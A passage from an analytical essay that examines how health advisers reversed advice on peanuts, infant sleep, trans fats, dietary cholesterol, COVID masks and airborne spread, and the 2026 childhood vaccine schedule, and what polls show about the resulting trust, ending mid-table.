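Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, reached a seemingly opposite result, that eminent coauthors lose few citations after misconduct. But they compared coauthors within a team, where readers who do not know who was at fault seem to suspect the less famous ones. Eminence may protect an author if readers can blame someone else, and otherwise increase the damage.

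Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, come closest to measuring the value of being open about errors. According to Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?*, they matched papers with others in the same field that had been gathering citations at a similar rate. After a retraction, each of the authors' earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of its citations per year. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

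Self-reporting is the closest to an open reversal in these records, because the researchers themselves announce that their old claim was wrong. In the other cases, someone else typically exposed the problem. The finding agrees with the experiments in which people thought better of scientists who admitted a problem than of those who denied it. It also concerns real scientists whose colleagues had relied on their work.

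But people who invent data rarely turn themselves in, so nearly all self-reported errors are presumably honest, and the other retractions include most of the fraud. In Azoulay, Furman and colleagues' sample of retractions with invalid findings, only 31% were clearly honest mistakes. Comparing self-reported retractions with the others therefore also compares honest authors with largely dishonest ones.

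Suppose, for example, that misconduct reduces citations to an author's earlier work by 10%, an honest error has no effect on them, and who reports the problem makes no difference. If every self-reported case is an honest error and 70% of the others involve misconduct, the self-reporters lose no citations and the others lose 7% on average. Lu and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern, but in this example self-reporting has no effect.

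A fairer test would compare honest errors that authors reported themselves with honest errors that other people exposed. If the self-reporters still did better, openness would be the likely reason, though they might just be more careful scientists who catch their mistakes sooner. Colleagues may also treat self-reporting as a sign that the error was honest. In that case openness does protect authors, but it would protect them less if dishonest authors learned to confess early.

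Citation records don't identify scientists who realise that a finding was wrong and quietly stop mentioning it. Lu and colleagues' results can therefore support the view that admitting an error is better than having it exposed, but not that it is better than staying silent when nobody notices.

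## Case histories from nutrition and infant care

Case histories of reversed advice, like citation records, leave out the changes that nobody noticed. If an organisation drops a recommendation quietly and no journalist, critic or historian finds out, the case never enters the record. Suppose organisations make 100 quiet reversals, outsiders discover 20 of them, and 15 of those discoveries cause a scandal. Anyone who counted only the known cases would conclude that 75% of quiet reversals end in scandal, when the true figure is 15%.

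Public reversals leave a record whatever happens next, but people retell some more often than others. Doctors often retell the reversals on peanuts and infant sleep because the new advice prevented illness and death. A case history also can't show what would have happened if the adviser had handled the change differently.

The stakes in these case histories were real, which is an advantage over the experiments. In the four cases below, a great many people had followed the old advice, and in at least three it probably harmed some of them.

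### Peanuts

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for US children's doctors, advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until the age of three. No trial had tested this advice. Doctors reasoned that children were more likely to become allergic to a food if their immune systems were exposed to it early.

In 2008 the AAP withdrew the advice, having found no convincing evidence that waiting beyond four to six months protected children. In the same year, Du Toit and colleagues reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in the UK as in Israel, where babies often eat peanut snacks. Their LEAP trial then tested whether eating peanut early prevents the allergy, in 640 babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. Half ate peanut regularly until the age of five and half avoided it. In 2015 the researchers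 reported that 17.2% of the children who avoided peanut had become allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who ate it, a fall in risk of more than 80% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The old advice had probably caused some peanut allergies.

In 2017, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US government research institute, published new guidance that recommended giving babies peanut products from as early as four to six months. According to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025), the guidance said most families could do this at home, but babies with severe eczema or egg allergy should have a skin or blood test first. An update in 2021 extended the advice to egg and other common allergens.

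The AAP's withdrawal in 2008 had three of the four marks of an open reversal. The AAP announced the change, named the old advice and gave the reason, but it did not tell parents what to do instead. Parents who had been keeping peanuts away from a baby learned only that this had no proven benefit. They waited nine years for a clear instruction because nobody had good enough evidence to give one until the LEAP trial.

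Even then, doctors took up the new advice only partly. In a survey that Gupta and colleagues published in 2020, 93% of US paediatricians knew about the 2017 guidelines, but only 29% said they followed them fully. The new advice was more complicated than the old, since doctors had to sort babies by risk and arrange tests for some.

The allergy figures are nevertheless encouraging. Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, compared the health records of young children from before and after the change. The share diagnosed with peanut allergy fell from 0.79% among children who entered the study in 2012–2014 to 0.45% among those who entered in 2017–2019, and the share with any food allergy of the same type fell from 1.46% to 0.93%. Gabryszewski estimates that early introduction has prevented a food allergy in about one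 infant in 200.

That estimate may give the guidelines too much credit. Allergic Living reports that milk allergy also fell over the same period, from 0.38% to 0.21%, and that experts who commented on the study could not explain why, since the 2017 guidelines dealt with peanut. That is a relative fall of 45%, slightly more than the 43% fall in peanut allergy, and it accounts for roughly a third of the total decline behind the figure of one in 200. Whatever reduced milk allergy, perhaps a change in how doctors diagnosed it, may have reduced the peanut figures too. HCPLive (2025) also quotes a caution that the participating practices may not represent all American children. The trial is much better evidence than the health records that introducing peanut early prevents allergy, but it can't show how many families acted on the advice.

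Nobody seems to have measured trust in the AAP before and after either change. The nearest figure comes from *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 American adults by the de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard's T.H. Chan School of Public Health. It found that 79% trusted the health recommendations of "healthcare provider groups", with the AAP given as one of three examples. Paediatricians evidently did not ruin their reputation by giving harmful advice about peanuts for eight years, but the poll can't show whether they lost any trust at the time and later regained it.

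### Infant sleep

Benjamin Spock, the most widely read American paediatrician of the last century, recommended laying babies on their front from the 1956 edition of his baby care book until 1985. According to *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, a paper that uses this history as a warning about weak evidence, doctors thought that babies on their front were less likely to choke on vomit, cried less and were less likely to develop a flattened head. The advice rested mainly on clinical experience, though some early research seemed to support it.

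Evidence that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies existed long before the advice changed. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues pooled the studies available at successive dates and found that, in those available by 1970, the odds of sudden infant death were about 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. They estimated that a systematic review at that time might have led to earlier action and prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

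Gilbert and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight. The 1970 estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47, and medical researchers did not yet routinely pool studies. An adviser at the time could reasonably have been unsure whether front sleeping was dangerous. Continuing to recommend it for another 15 years or more is harder to excuse. Later studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were between 2.3 and 13.1 times as high for front sleepers, according to *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*.

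New Zealand and the UK began national campaigns in 1991. The AAP advised American parents in 1992 to lay healthy babies on their side or back, and the US government's "Back to Sleep" campaign followed in 1994. These campaigns publicised the new advice prominently, explained the reason for it and gave parents specific instructions. They also warned against front sleeping, but did not identify it as the organisers' own earlier advice. The advice to lay babies on their front had come from books, hospital wards and family doctors, so no single organisation had to tell bereaved parents that its recommendation might have contributed to a death.

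Parents changed their behaviour quickly. In 2000 the AAP reported that the share of American babies who slept on their front had fallen from more than 70% to about 20% since its 1992 advice, and that the rate of sudden infant death had fallen by more than 40%. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also describes a sharp fall in the late 1990s, with slower progress since. Deaths also fell in other countries that adopted the advice, so an unrelated American trend is unlikely to have been responsible.

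The AAP's new advice in 1992 allowed side sleeping, but the AAP later corrected this and recommended only the back, because babies on their side also face a somewhat higher risk. About a fifth of American mothers still don't put their babies down on their back. That figure is weak evidence of distrust, since a tired parent may believe the advice and still try whatever position gets the baby to sleep.

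Finland came closer to reversing its advice quietly. Sudden infant deaths were already rare there, so the country ran no national campaign. According to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*, a study of flattened heads in infants, clinics gradually began recommending back sleeping in the 1990s, and the formal guidelines changed in 2000. Maternity clinics still often advised side sleeping in the early 2000s. This suggests that when advice changes without an announcement, even the adviser's own staff can keep giving the old advice, though Finland also had less reason to hurry because it had few deaths.

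The Finnish researchers found that flattened heads became more common as back sleeping spread, so the old advice did have one of the minor benefits claimed for it. Parents will notice a flattened head, and they are less likely to feel misled if someone told them to expect it. Advisers who reverse a recommendation may leave out that warning if they treat everything about the old one as wrong.

As with peanuts, nobody seems to have asked parents before and after the campaigns how much they trusted the doctors who had given them the opposite advice.

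### Trans fats

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American advocacy group founded in 1971, publishes nutrition advice and campaigns on it. In the 1980s it pressed restaurants to stop frying in beef fat and palm oil because both are high in saturated fat. Restaurants usually switched to partially hydrogenated vegetable oil, which is liquid oil treated with hydrogen so that it keeps longer and withstands frying. This process creates trans fats.

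CSPI called Burger King's switch in 1986 "a great boon to Americans' arteries", according to NPR's *The Forgotten Fascinating Saga of Crisco* (2012). The sociologist David Schleifer, whose work NPR draws on, argues that pressure from activists was crucial in persuading the fast-food chains to switch. McDonald's gave up its blend of beef fat and vegetable oil in 1990.

The advice had respectable support at the time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had commissioned expert reviews in 1976 and 1985, and the second found "little reason for concern" about trans fats at the levels people were eating. Some preliminary studies had suggested otherwise. From 1990, better studies showed that trans fats raise "bad" cholesterol and lower "good" cholesterol, so they are probably worse for the heart than the fats they had replaced. Food companies funded a study they hoped would clear trans fats, but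 it confirmed these results.

CSPI quickly reversed its position on trans fats. In October 1993 it wrote to the FDA, citing ten recent studies, and in February 1994 it petitioned for trans fats to be listed on food labels. Ten years later it asked the FDA to ban partially hydrogenated oils. It explained its reasons in detail and said clearly what companies and consumers should do.

CSPI's own histories, however, omit the earlier position. The background section of its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2004) explains at length why the FDA had thought these oils safe, but CSPI first appears in that history in October 1993, as a critic. The timeline in CSPI's *Artificial Trans Fat* also begins in 1993. In *A Candid Interview With Michael Jacobson* (Palmer, 2012), the group's founder says that trans fat "used to be thought of as innocuous", without saying who thought so. These accounts don't show what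 CSPI told its subscribers in the early 1990s, but someone who relied on them would not learn that it had ever reversed itself.

Critics noticed CSPI's omission. The American Council on Science and Health, a rival advocacy group, accused CSPI of complaining about a problem it had created. When CSPI sued KFC for frying in trans fats, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2006) pointed out that CSPI was among the "consumer groups" that had pushed restaurants towards those oils. The council was right about the history, but it also wrongly said that CSPI was exaggerating the danger of trans fats. Hiding a reversal gives an adviser's opponents a true accusation that they can use to support false ones.

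The campaign against trans fats succeeded. Schleifer's *Ask Not What Product Labeling Can Do For You* reports that manufacturers had removed them from at least 10,000 American products by 2009. Most did so because of the labelling rule, which the FDA announced in 2003 and brought into force in 2006. Consumers had little to do with it, since only 18% of those surveyed in 2005 saw trans fats as a major nutritional concern, according to Bunk's *Fear of Frying*. The FDA withdrew its approval of partially hydrogenated oils in 2015. Estimates of the benefit vary widely, and many are projections. In 1999 the FDA expected labelling to save 2,500 to 5,600 lives a year, but by 2003, using different assumptions, it expected 240 to 480 or more.

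There is no sign that CSPI lost its audience. Jacobson told Palmer that its newsletter's circulation "soared in the 1990s" and reached a million. Circulation was about 850,000 in 2004 and more than 900,000 in 2012. In 2026 CSPI was still prominent enough to publish its own alternative to the federal dietary guidelines, as Green Queen's *Less Meat, More Plants* reports. Subscriptions are a poor measure of trust, though. CSPI's studies of Chinese food, Italian food and cinema popcorn brought it worldwide publicity from 1993, which could easily have hidden a loss. Its subscribers may not have heard about the reversal, or may not have cared, since the group had been on the side of public health both times.

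The wider field may also have been harmed. The food scientist Tom Brenna says in Science News' *How trans fats oozed into our diet and out again* (2015) that nutrition has squandered its credibility by moving people from one fat to another. This is one expert's impression, but it fits the surveys and experiments in which contradictory food news caused confusion and backlash.

### Dietary cholesterol and fat

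The US government revises its Dietary Guidelines for Americans every five years. The guidelines set standards for school meals and other federal programmes, and many health professionals rely on them. The 2010 edition advised people to eat less than 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day, about the amount in one and a half large eggs. This advice was based on findings that high blood cholesterol increases the risk of heart disease and that eating cholesterol can raise its level in the blood.

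Eating cholesterol turned out to have only a small effect on blood cholesterol for most people, much smaller than that of saturated fat. In February 2015 the US government's scientific advisory committee reported no appreciable relationship between dietary and blood cholesterol. It dropped the limit on dietary cholesterol and said it was no longer a "nutrient of concern for overconsumption".

The final guidelines handled this awkwardly. They stated that the 300-milligram limit had been dropped because there was not enough evidence to set a number. But they also said that people should still eat as little dietary cholesterol as possible, so a reader deciding whether to eat a second egg could find support for either choice.

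The guidelines dropped the limit on total fat more quietly. The 2005 edition recommended getting 20% to 35% of calories from fat. The 2015 edition left this out and gave its main advice about saturated fat instead, although a table at the back still listed the old range. As the experiment on diet articles suggested, many Americans had heard for decades that low-fat diets were healthy, and an agency does not correct such a familiar message just by no longer repeating it.

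The next large change came on 7 January 2026, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, publicly announced new dietary guidelines and a new food pyramid. According to ConsultantLive's *New Dietary Guidelines Draw Criticism For High Fat Dairy, Protein Recommendations*, the guidelines recommended prioritising protein at every meal and choosing full-fat dairy without added sugar. Earlier federal advice had favoured low-fat dairy. The new guidelines also recommended eating less sugar and highly processed food, which most nutrition scientists welcomed.

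The government announced the change and told people what to eat, but its instructions conflict. The guidelines keep the old limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat, but Brown University Health's *The 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines and Heart Health* points out that anyone who eats the recommended servings of animal foods will exceed it. The scientific advisory committee had recommended getting fats from plant oils, nuts and fish, and the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future reports experts' complaints that the government was not open about how it reached different conclusions.

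The American Heart Association soon warned that the government's advice on red meat and salt could lead people to exceed the limits on saturated fat and sodium. It then published its own guidance, which Scientific American's *Eat More Plant-Based Protein Instead of Meat* describes as largely unchanged since 2021 and directly at odds with parts of the federal version. Americans therefore faced changed advice and conflict among experts at the same time, and in the 2022 government survey it was conflict that was associated with much lower trust.

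Polls taken within three months of the announcement seem to conflict. In a poll by the de Beaumont Foundation and Harvard's school of public health, 60% of adults supported the changes. In the same month, Verasight's *Just one in three Americans trust the new dietary guidelines* (2026) found that only 35% trusted somewhat or a great deal that the recommendations were based on sound scientific evidence, while 26% did not trust this at all.

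The two results are compatible, because people can like advice without trusting the adviser's science. In the Harvard poll, 90% supported limiting sugar and highly processed food, which they probably already believed in, and 62% supported eating more beef and whole milk. Half of respondents thought "big agriculture" had influenced the guidelines too much. Overall, 83% of Republicans supported the changes, compared with 37% of Democrats.

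Few people seem to have changed what they eat. A poll by the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns for plant-based diets, found that 18% had changed their diet because of the guidelines. The most common changes were eating more fruit and vegetables, while only 27% mentioned full-fat dairy and 40% said they were limiting saturated fat. If those figures are right, many people responded to the new guidelines by doing what earlier guidelines had recommended.

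None of these polls shows how much the reversal reduced trust, because none of the pollsters had asked the same questions about the previous guidelines. The best surveys of trends come from the International Food Information Council (IFIC), which food companies help to fund. IFIC's *Americans' Trust In Food & Nutrition Science* (2026) reports that in December 2025, a month before the new guidelines came out, 72% of Americans said that advice on what to eat always seems to be changing, and 64% trusted nutrition science. At least 36% therefore held both views. The share who saw constant change had fallen from 79% in 2024, but trust had also fallen slightly, from 68%. If the impression of constant change were the main influence on trust, trust should have risen.

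### Openness, clear instructions and health gains

The table scores each reversal on the four marks.

| Reversal | Announced the change | Named the old advice | Gave a reason | Said what to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infant sleep, early 1990s | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Trans fats (CSPI), 1993–94 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dietary cholesterol, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
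| Full-fat dairy, 2026 | Yes | In part | Disputed | Yes, but inconsistently |

Openness does not explain which advisers kept their standing. CSPI was the least open about its past and kept its readers, while the government announced its 2026 guidelines as publicly as it could and convinced only about a third of the public that they rested on good science. This is weak evidence against the idea that openness preserves standing, because the cases differ in many other ways and CSPI's reversal is the kind of case most affected by selection bias. Other groups may have done the same thing and lost no support because nobody found out, or lost so much that they closed and left no one to interview.

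Having a clear replacement action explains behaviour better. Parents could follow "lay your baby on its back" the same night and at no cost, and most of them did. When the AAP withdrew its peanut advice in 2008, it gave parents nothing to do instead, and the detailed instructions of 2017 reached them through doctors who mostly applied them only in part. The cholesterol advice contained two messages at once. For trans fats, only a few thousand manufacturers had to act, and the labelling rule gave them a commercial reason to do so whether or not anyone trusted CSPI. Advisers about to reverse a recommendation should therefore have the new instruction ready if the evidence allows one, but they should not wait for one if people are being harmed in the meantime. This is why the AAP was right to withdraw its peanut advice when it did.

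Visible health gains are the most plausible explanation for paediatricians' good standing, but the timing fits only one of the two cases. Sudden infant deaths fell within a few years of the campaigns, soon enough to vindicate the new advice while people still remembered the old. The fall in peanut allergy did not appear in a large American study until 2025, 17 years after the AAP withdrew its advice, and parents could not tell whether the change had spared their own child an allergy. Something else must have protected paediatricians' reputation until then. Most parents deal with a doctor they know, and the Harvard poll found that 88% of Americans trust doctors' recommendations, whereas 53% trust the FDA's.

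The cause of each change may matter as much as any of these factors. Paediatricians and CSPI changed their advice because better studies had appeared, and those studies have held up. The 2026 guidelines departed from the advice of the government's own scientific committee after a change of political leadership, and the public divided by party. If a committee of independent scientists had recommended full-fat dairy on the strength of a large trial, the public might have reacted differently to the same announcement.

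Everything here about trust is guesswork. No survey appears to have asked people about the adviser both before and after the changes in advice on peanuts, infant sleep and trans fats, or the 2015 change on cholesterol. For 2026, there are polls from after the change, and the Harvard poll also has figures from a year earlier, but those concern the CDC and state and local health departments, none of which issued the guidelines.

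## Case histories from the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccine policy

Pollsters have asked Americans about their health agencies many times since 2020, so there are figures on trust from before and after the pandemic reversals. No such figures exist for the reversals on peanuts and infant sleep. The pandemic reversals were also made openly, except that the World Health Organization (WHO) quietly changed its position on whether the virus spreads through the air.

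| Change | Old advice | New advice | Marks of openness missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, 3 April 2020 (CDC) | The public should not buy masks | Wear a cloth covering where distance is hard to keep | None |
| Masks after vaccination, 13 May 2021 (CDC) | Keep wearing a mask indoors | No mask needed in most places | None |
| Masks after vaccination, 27 July 2021 (CDC) | No mask needed in most places | Wear one indoors where the virus is spreading widely | None |
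| Airborne spread, March 2020 to December 2021 (WHO) | The virus is "NOT airborne" | It can spread through the air at short and long range | Announcement, old position, reason |
| Isolation, 27 December 2021 (CDC) | Ten days | Five days, then five in a mask | None |
| Childhood vaccines, 5 January 2026 (CDC) | Routine vaccines against 17 diseases | Routine vaccines against 11 | None |

The CDC's reversals still drew heavy criticism, mostly over matters the four marks don't cover, such as whether the stated reason was complete and whether other experts accepted it.

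### Masks in early 2020

On 29 February 2020, Surgeon General Adams wrote that masks "are NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the virus, but that if health workers couldn't get them, those workers and their communities would be at risk. Many people asked why nurses needed something that didn't work. A fitted respirator on a trained nurse beside a coughing patient does more than a loose mask on a bus passenger, but the message did not allow for this explanation.

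The mask shortage shaped the advice. Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said in June 2020 that officials had worried about masks running out for health workers. Reason's *A New York Times Reporter Claims Americans Distrust the Government's COVID-19 Advice*, an opinion piece from August 2021, goes further, arguing that the explanation officials gave in April 2020 was also misleading. They said they had changed their advice because people without symptoms could spread the virus, but experts had recognised that danger for months.

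The officials have a fair defence. Even the same article describes the early evidence for masks as "pretty meager", and they had only days to decide. Panic buying would have harmed hospitals at once, while the benefit of masks for the public was unproven. The officials never hid the shortage, which Adams mentioned in the original message and again on 3 April. They also reversed the advice within five weeks, whereas doctors took decades to stop telling parents to lay babies on their fronts.

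The defence justifies the decision better than the wording. "We don't know whether masks help the public, and hospitals need them more" would have been accurate in February, and the CDC could have changed its advice in April without contradicting that statement. Sandman's complaint that officials avoid owning their mistakes also applies here. Adams explained in April what scientists had learned, but he did not say that the certainty of his February message had been unjustified. An apology would have had to include that admission, and the four marks don't require an apology.

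On 6 April, three days after the CDC changed its advice, the WHO still said that the evidence did not support wide use of masks by healthy people. On 5 June, it began recommending fabric masks for the public in places where the virus was widespread and distancing was difficult. The two agencies had disagreed for two months. In the 2022 government survey, people who often saw experts disagree were much less likely to trust health agencies.

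Researchers happened to be running a national survey when the CDC changed its advice on masks. *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* compares 3,485 people who answered on 3 or 4 April with 448 who answered over the next three days, when the news had had at least a full day to spread. The share who said they had worn a mask in public rose from 48% to 69%, and the share who had bought masks rose from 43% to 59%.

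Those raw figures exaggerate the effect, because the two groups were very different. People of colour made up 29% of the first group and 84% of the second, while Republicans made up 39% and 23%. After adjusting for these differences and for income and region, the researchers estimated that mask wearing rose by the 12 percentage points mentioned earlier and mask buying by seven. Both estimates are rough because the samples differed so much. But the recommendation probably caused much of the rise, since mask wearing increased more than any of the 22 other precautions in the survey, and web searches for "face mask" peaked on 4 April while searches for hand washing did not.

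Trust in President Trump made no difference to how much people's mask wearing increased. The survey had no question about what kind of masks people had bought, so some may have bought the medical masks that Adams had asked them to leave for health workers. It also can't show whether the reversal made anyone trust the CDC less.

### Masks for vaccinated people in 2021

On 13 May 2021, with almost no notice to governors, the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, announced that fully vaccinated people could take part in indoor and outdoor activities "without wearing a mask or physical distancing". According to BuzzFeed News' *Basically Everyone Is Mad At The CDC For Being So Confusing*, the announcement took three minutes of a White House briefing, and Walensky cited two new studies showing that vaccines worked against variants of the virus.

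Walensky said that the agency was following the science and wanted to show people that getting vaccinated was worthwhile. The communication experts who spoke to BuzzFeed News mostly criticised the delivery rather than the science. Matthew Seeger, who had helped write the CDC's communication guidance, said that changing the advice suddenly and without warning, after a year of urging people to wear masks, would leave them "feeling blindsided". Others pointed out that everybody would hear the instruction, although it was only for vaccinated people. Shopkeepers could not tell who was vaccinated, and the instruction gave no guidance to parents of children too young to get the vaccine.

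Less than eleven weeks later, on 27 July, the CDC asked vaccinated people to wear masks indoors again wherever the virus was spreading widely. Three days later it published the main evidence, which came from a Massachusetts outbreak in which about three-quarters of those infected were vaccinated. This was the best justified of the mask changes. Even Reason accepts that the CDC changed its advice because of a new development, the Delta variant, against which vaccines were less effective at preventing infection. But it adds that well-informed people could disagree about both changes.

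The New York Times reporter whom the article criticises thought that officials had not stressed enough in May that masks might be needed again. Walensky had said at the briefing that the recommendations might have to change if things got worse, but hardly anyone seems to have remembered this, much as participants in the British antibiotics experiment failed to take in a one-sentence warning. The headline was that vaccinated people could take off their masks. A warning that advice may change has to be nearly as prominent as the advice itself, or it will get lost in the news coverage.

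### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and that these droplets were too heavy to hang in the air. Keeping a metre apart, washing hands and cleaning surfaces make sense if droplets cause most infections. If the virus lingers in the air, people should open windows and wear better masks, and a metre may not be enough in a stuffy room.

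The WHO gave up this position gradually. In early July 2020, 239 scientists publicly asked health agencies to recognise airborne spread, and within days a WHO brief conceded that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. On 30 April 2021 the WHO edited a web page to say that the virus could spread in such places because small particles stay suspended or travel further than a metre. On 23 December 2021 it used the word "airborne" on that page for spread at both short and long range. It had published advice on ventilation during this period, so people could find out what to do. But it never announced that its position had changed, mentioned the March 2020 statement or explained why that statement had been wrong.

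This is probably the most important quiet reversal in public health. Thousands of scientists were watching for the change, and within a week of the April 2021 edit the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had described it in The New York Times. In the earlier calculation, an adviser should have put the chance of detection close to 100%, so reversing quietly had no advantage. The quiet reversal also gave hospitals, schools and employers no clear signal to stop relying on the old statement.

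The WHO's own explanation is that scientific disciplines had been using "airborne", "aerosol" and "droplet" in different senses. It published this finding in an April 2024 report on terminology, after long consultation with outside experts and four large public health agencies. Specialists in hospital infection traditionally kept "airborne" for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, which call for special isolation rooms and respirators, while physicists use the word for anything people inhale from the air. The WHO proposed the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of all sizes and dropped the old size cut-off between droplets and aerosols. It distinguished only between inhaling the particles and having them land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes.

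The WHO's March 2020 statement that COVID-19 was not airborne seems much less strange if "airborne" is read in the sense hospitals use. The WHO was also recommending airborne precautions at the time for medical procedures that create aerosols. However, it had addressed the post to the public, who use the word in its ordinary sense, and confusion over terms can't explain why it took so long to emphasise ventilation. In November 2022, shortly before leaving her job as the WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan told Science that the organisation should have called the virus airborne much earlier and that the delay had harmed it. Hers was the clearest admission, and the models of reputation would predict that it would come from someone who did not have to stay and face the criticism.

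### Five days of isolation

On 27 December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading, the CDC cut its recommended isolation period from ten days to five for infected people who had no symptoms or whose symptoms were clearing up. It advised them to wear a mask around others for five more days. The agency explained that most transmission happens in the day or two before symptoms begin and the two or three days after.

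The scientific reason was real, but it was not the only one. Infections had left airlines and hospitals short of staff, and six days before the announcement Delta Air Lines had written to the CDC to ask for a five-day isolation period for vaccinated people. Two days after the announcement, Walensky said on television that the decision also had a lot to do with what the CDC thought people would tolerate. This is reasonable, because a five-day rule that most people follow may prevent more infections than a ten-day rule that most ignore. But it is a judgement about behaviour, and people who had first heard only about the science could take it as an admission that the CDC had not been candid with them.

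Doctors objected most to the lack of a test requirement. Some people are still infectious after five days, and the CDC did not ask for a negative result before they went back to work. On 4 January 2022 it added that people who wanted a test could take one around the fifth day. The next day the American Medical Association, the largest US association of doctors, called the recommendations confusing and warned that they risked spreading the virus further.

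Gretton and colleagues suspected that the public more easily forgives a move towards less caution. Even if they are right, experts who think that relaxing the advice endangers others can object strongly, and the public hears from those experts too.

### The childhood vaccine schedule in 2025 and 2026

Experts objected to the length of isolation but did not doubt that the CDC was trying to weigh the evidence. Many began to doubt it after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in 2025. That June, Kennedy removed all 17 members of the independent panel that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose their replacements. In November the CDC changed its statement on vaccines and autism. In December it narrowed its recommendation for the hepatitis B vaccine from all newborns to those whose mothers had the virus or had not been tested, leaving other parents to decide with a doctor.

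The largest change came on 5 January 2026. According to KFF, this and other changes since October reduced the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. The CDC no longer recommended vaccines against flu and COVID-19, among others, for all children.

The government announced the new schedule openly, made clear which vaccines had lost their routine recommendation and told parents what applied instead. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), an executive order from August, cites the practice of other developed countries, religious liberty and parental authority as reasons. Axios (2026) notes that the January changes brought the U.S. schedule closer to Denmark's. But KFF says they made the country an outlier among similar nations, so the two sides disagree even about the international comparison used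 to justify the change.

Drug Topics (2026) reports that in January the AAP published its own schedule and declined to endorse the CDC's, for the first time since the two organisations agreed in 1993 to keep a single one. On hepatitis B, it recommended what the CDC had recommended until December. The AAP and other medical groups also sued. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that on 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the January cuts and set aside the new panel's votes. The judge found that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" members. The government appealed only against the part of the order that barred 13 of those members. The panel had not met again by early October.

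President Trump tried another route on 10 August, with the executive order that refers to other countries' practice. The order calls for replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with separate ones. The AAP and the AMA opposed it, according to Patient Care Online's *New Childhood Vaccine Executive Order Draws Criticism From AAP, AMA, NFID* (2026). In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and states were increasingly setting vaccine policy regardless of federal advice.

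Kennedy had predicted that the January change would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF polled 1,426 adults later that month. Of the half who had heard at least something about the change, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Even among supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement, 27% said less and 28% said more.

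Answers like these are best read with caution, because people who already distrusted an agency can use the question to complain about it. The 53% is roughly 27% of all adults, yet 47% trusted the CDC for vaccine information, about the same share as in September. Trust fell among Democrats, but for many people the new schedule probably confirmed an opinion they already held.

Many Americans now say they would follow doctors' organisations over the government. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026), a February survey of 1,650 adults, 77% were confident that the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) gives trustworthy public health information, compared with 73% for the American Medical Association and 60% for the CDC. 42% said they would accept the AAP's advice, and 11% the CDC's, if the two disagreed about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B.

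Although the AAP led, 32% weren't sure and 16% would accept neither. Experts who reject an agency's grounds for a reversal can limit the damage by continuing to give the old advice, but here nearly half of the public had no adviser it would follow. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA Than CDC* found a similar pattern in November 2025, before the schedule changed. In a conflict over vaccine safety, 35% would have sided with the AMA and 16% with the CDC.

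Vaccines themselves have kept most of their support. In January, KFF found that 81% of adults were confident that the combined measles vaccine is safe for children, including at least eight in ten in each party. In October, KFF found that confidence in many long-standing vaccines was still high in both parties, although about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier. Brenan (2026) reports in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* that more than seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination in November, fewer than in earlier decades. People can evidently lose trust in an agency without giving up what it used to recommend, particularly when their own doctor still recommends it.

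### Trust in health agencies by party

In 2020, 85% of Americans trusted the CDC on the coronavirus, including 90% of Republicans, according to KFF's *Poll* (2026). By September 2023, only 40% of Republicans trusted it for information on vaccines, according to Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*. The share among Democrats that month was 88%. It then dropped to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026, while the Republican share changed little, at 43%.

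KFF asked about the coronavirus in 2020 and about vaccines later, so the first comparison is rough, but the gap between the parties is far too large for the change in wording to explain. Democrats and Republicans saw the same reversals on masks and isolation, and afterward nearly nine in ten Democrats still trusted the CDC. If changes of advice destroyed trust by themselves, Democrats should have lost much of it by 2023, but they lost it later, when Republicans took control of the agency.

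Other polls, including one by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, also show a fall after 2025, though they disagree about its size.

| Poll | What respondents trusted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation | CDC's health recommendations | 77% (spring) | 50% (spring) |
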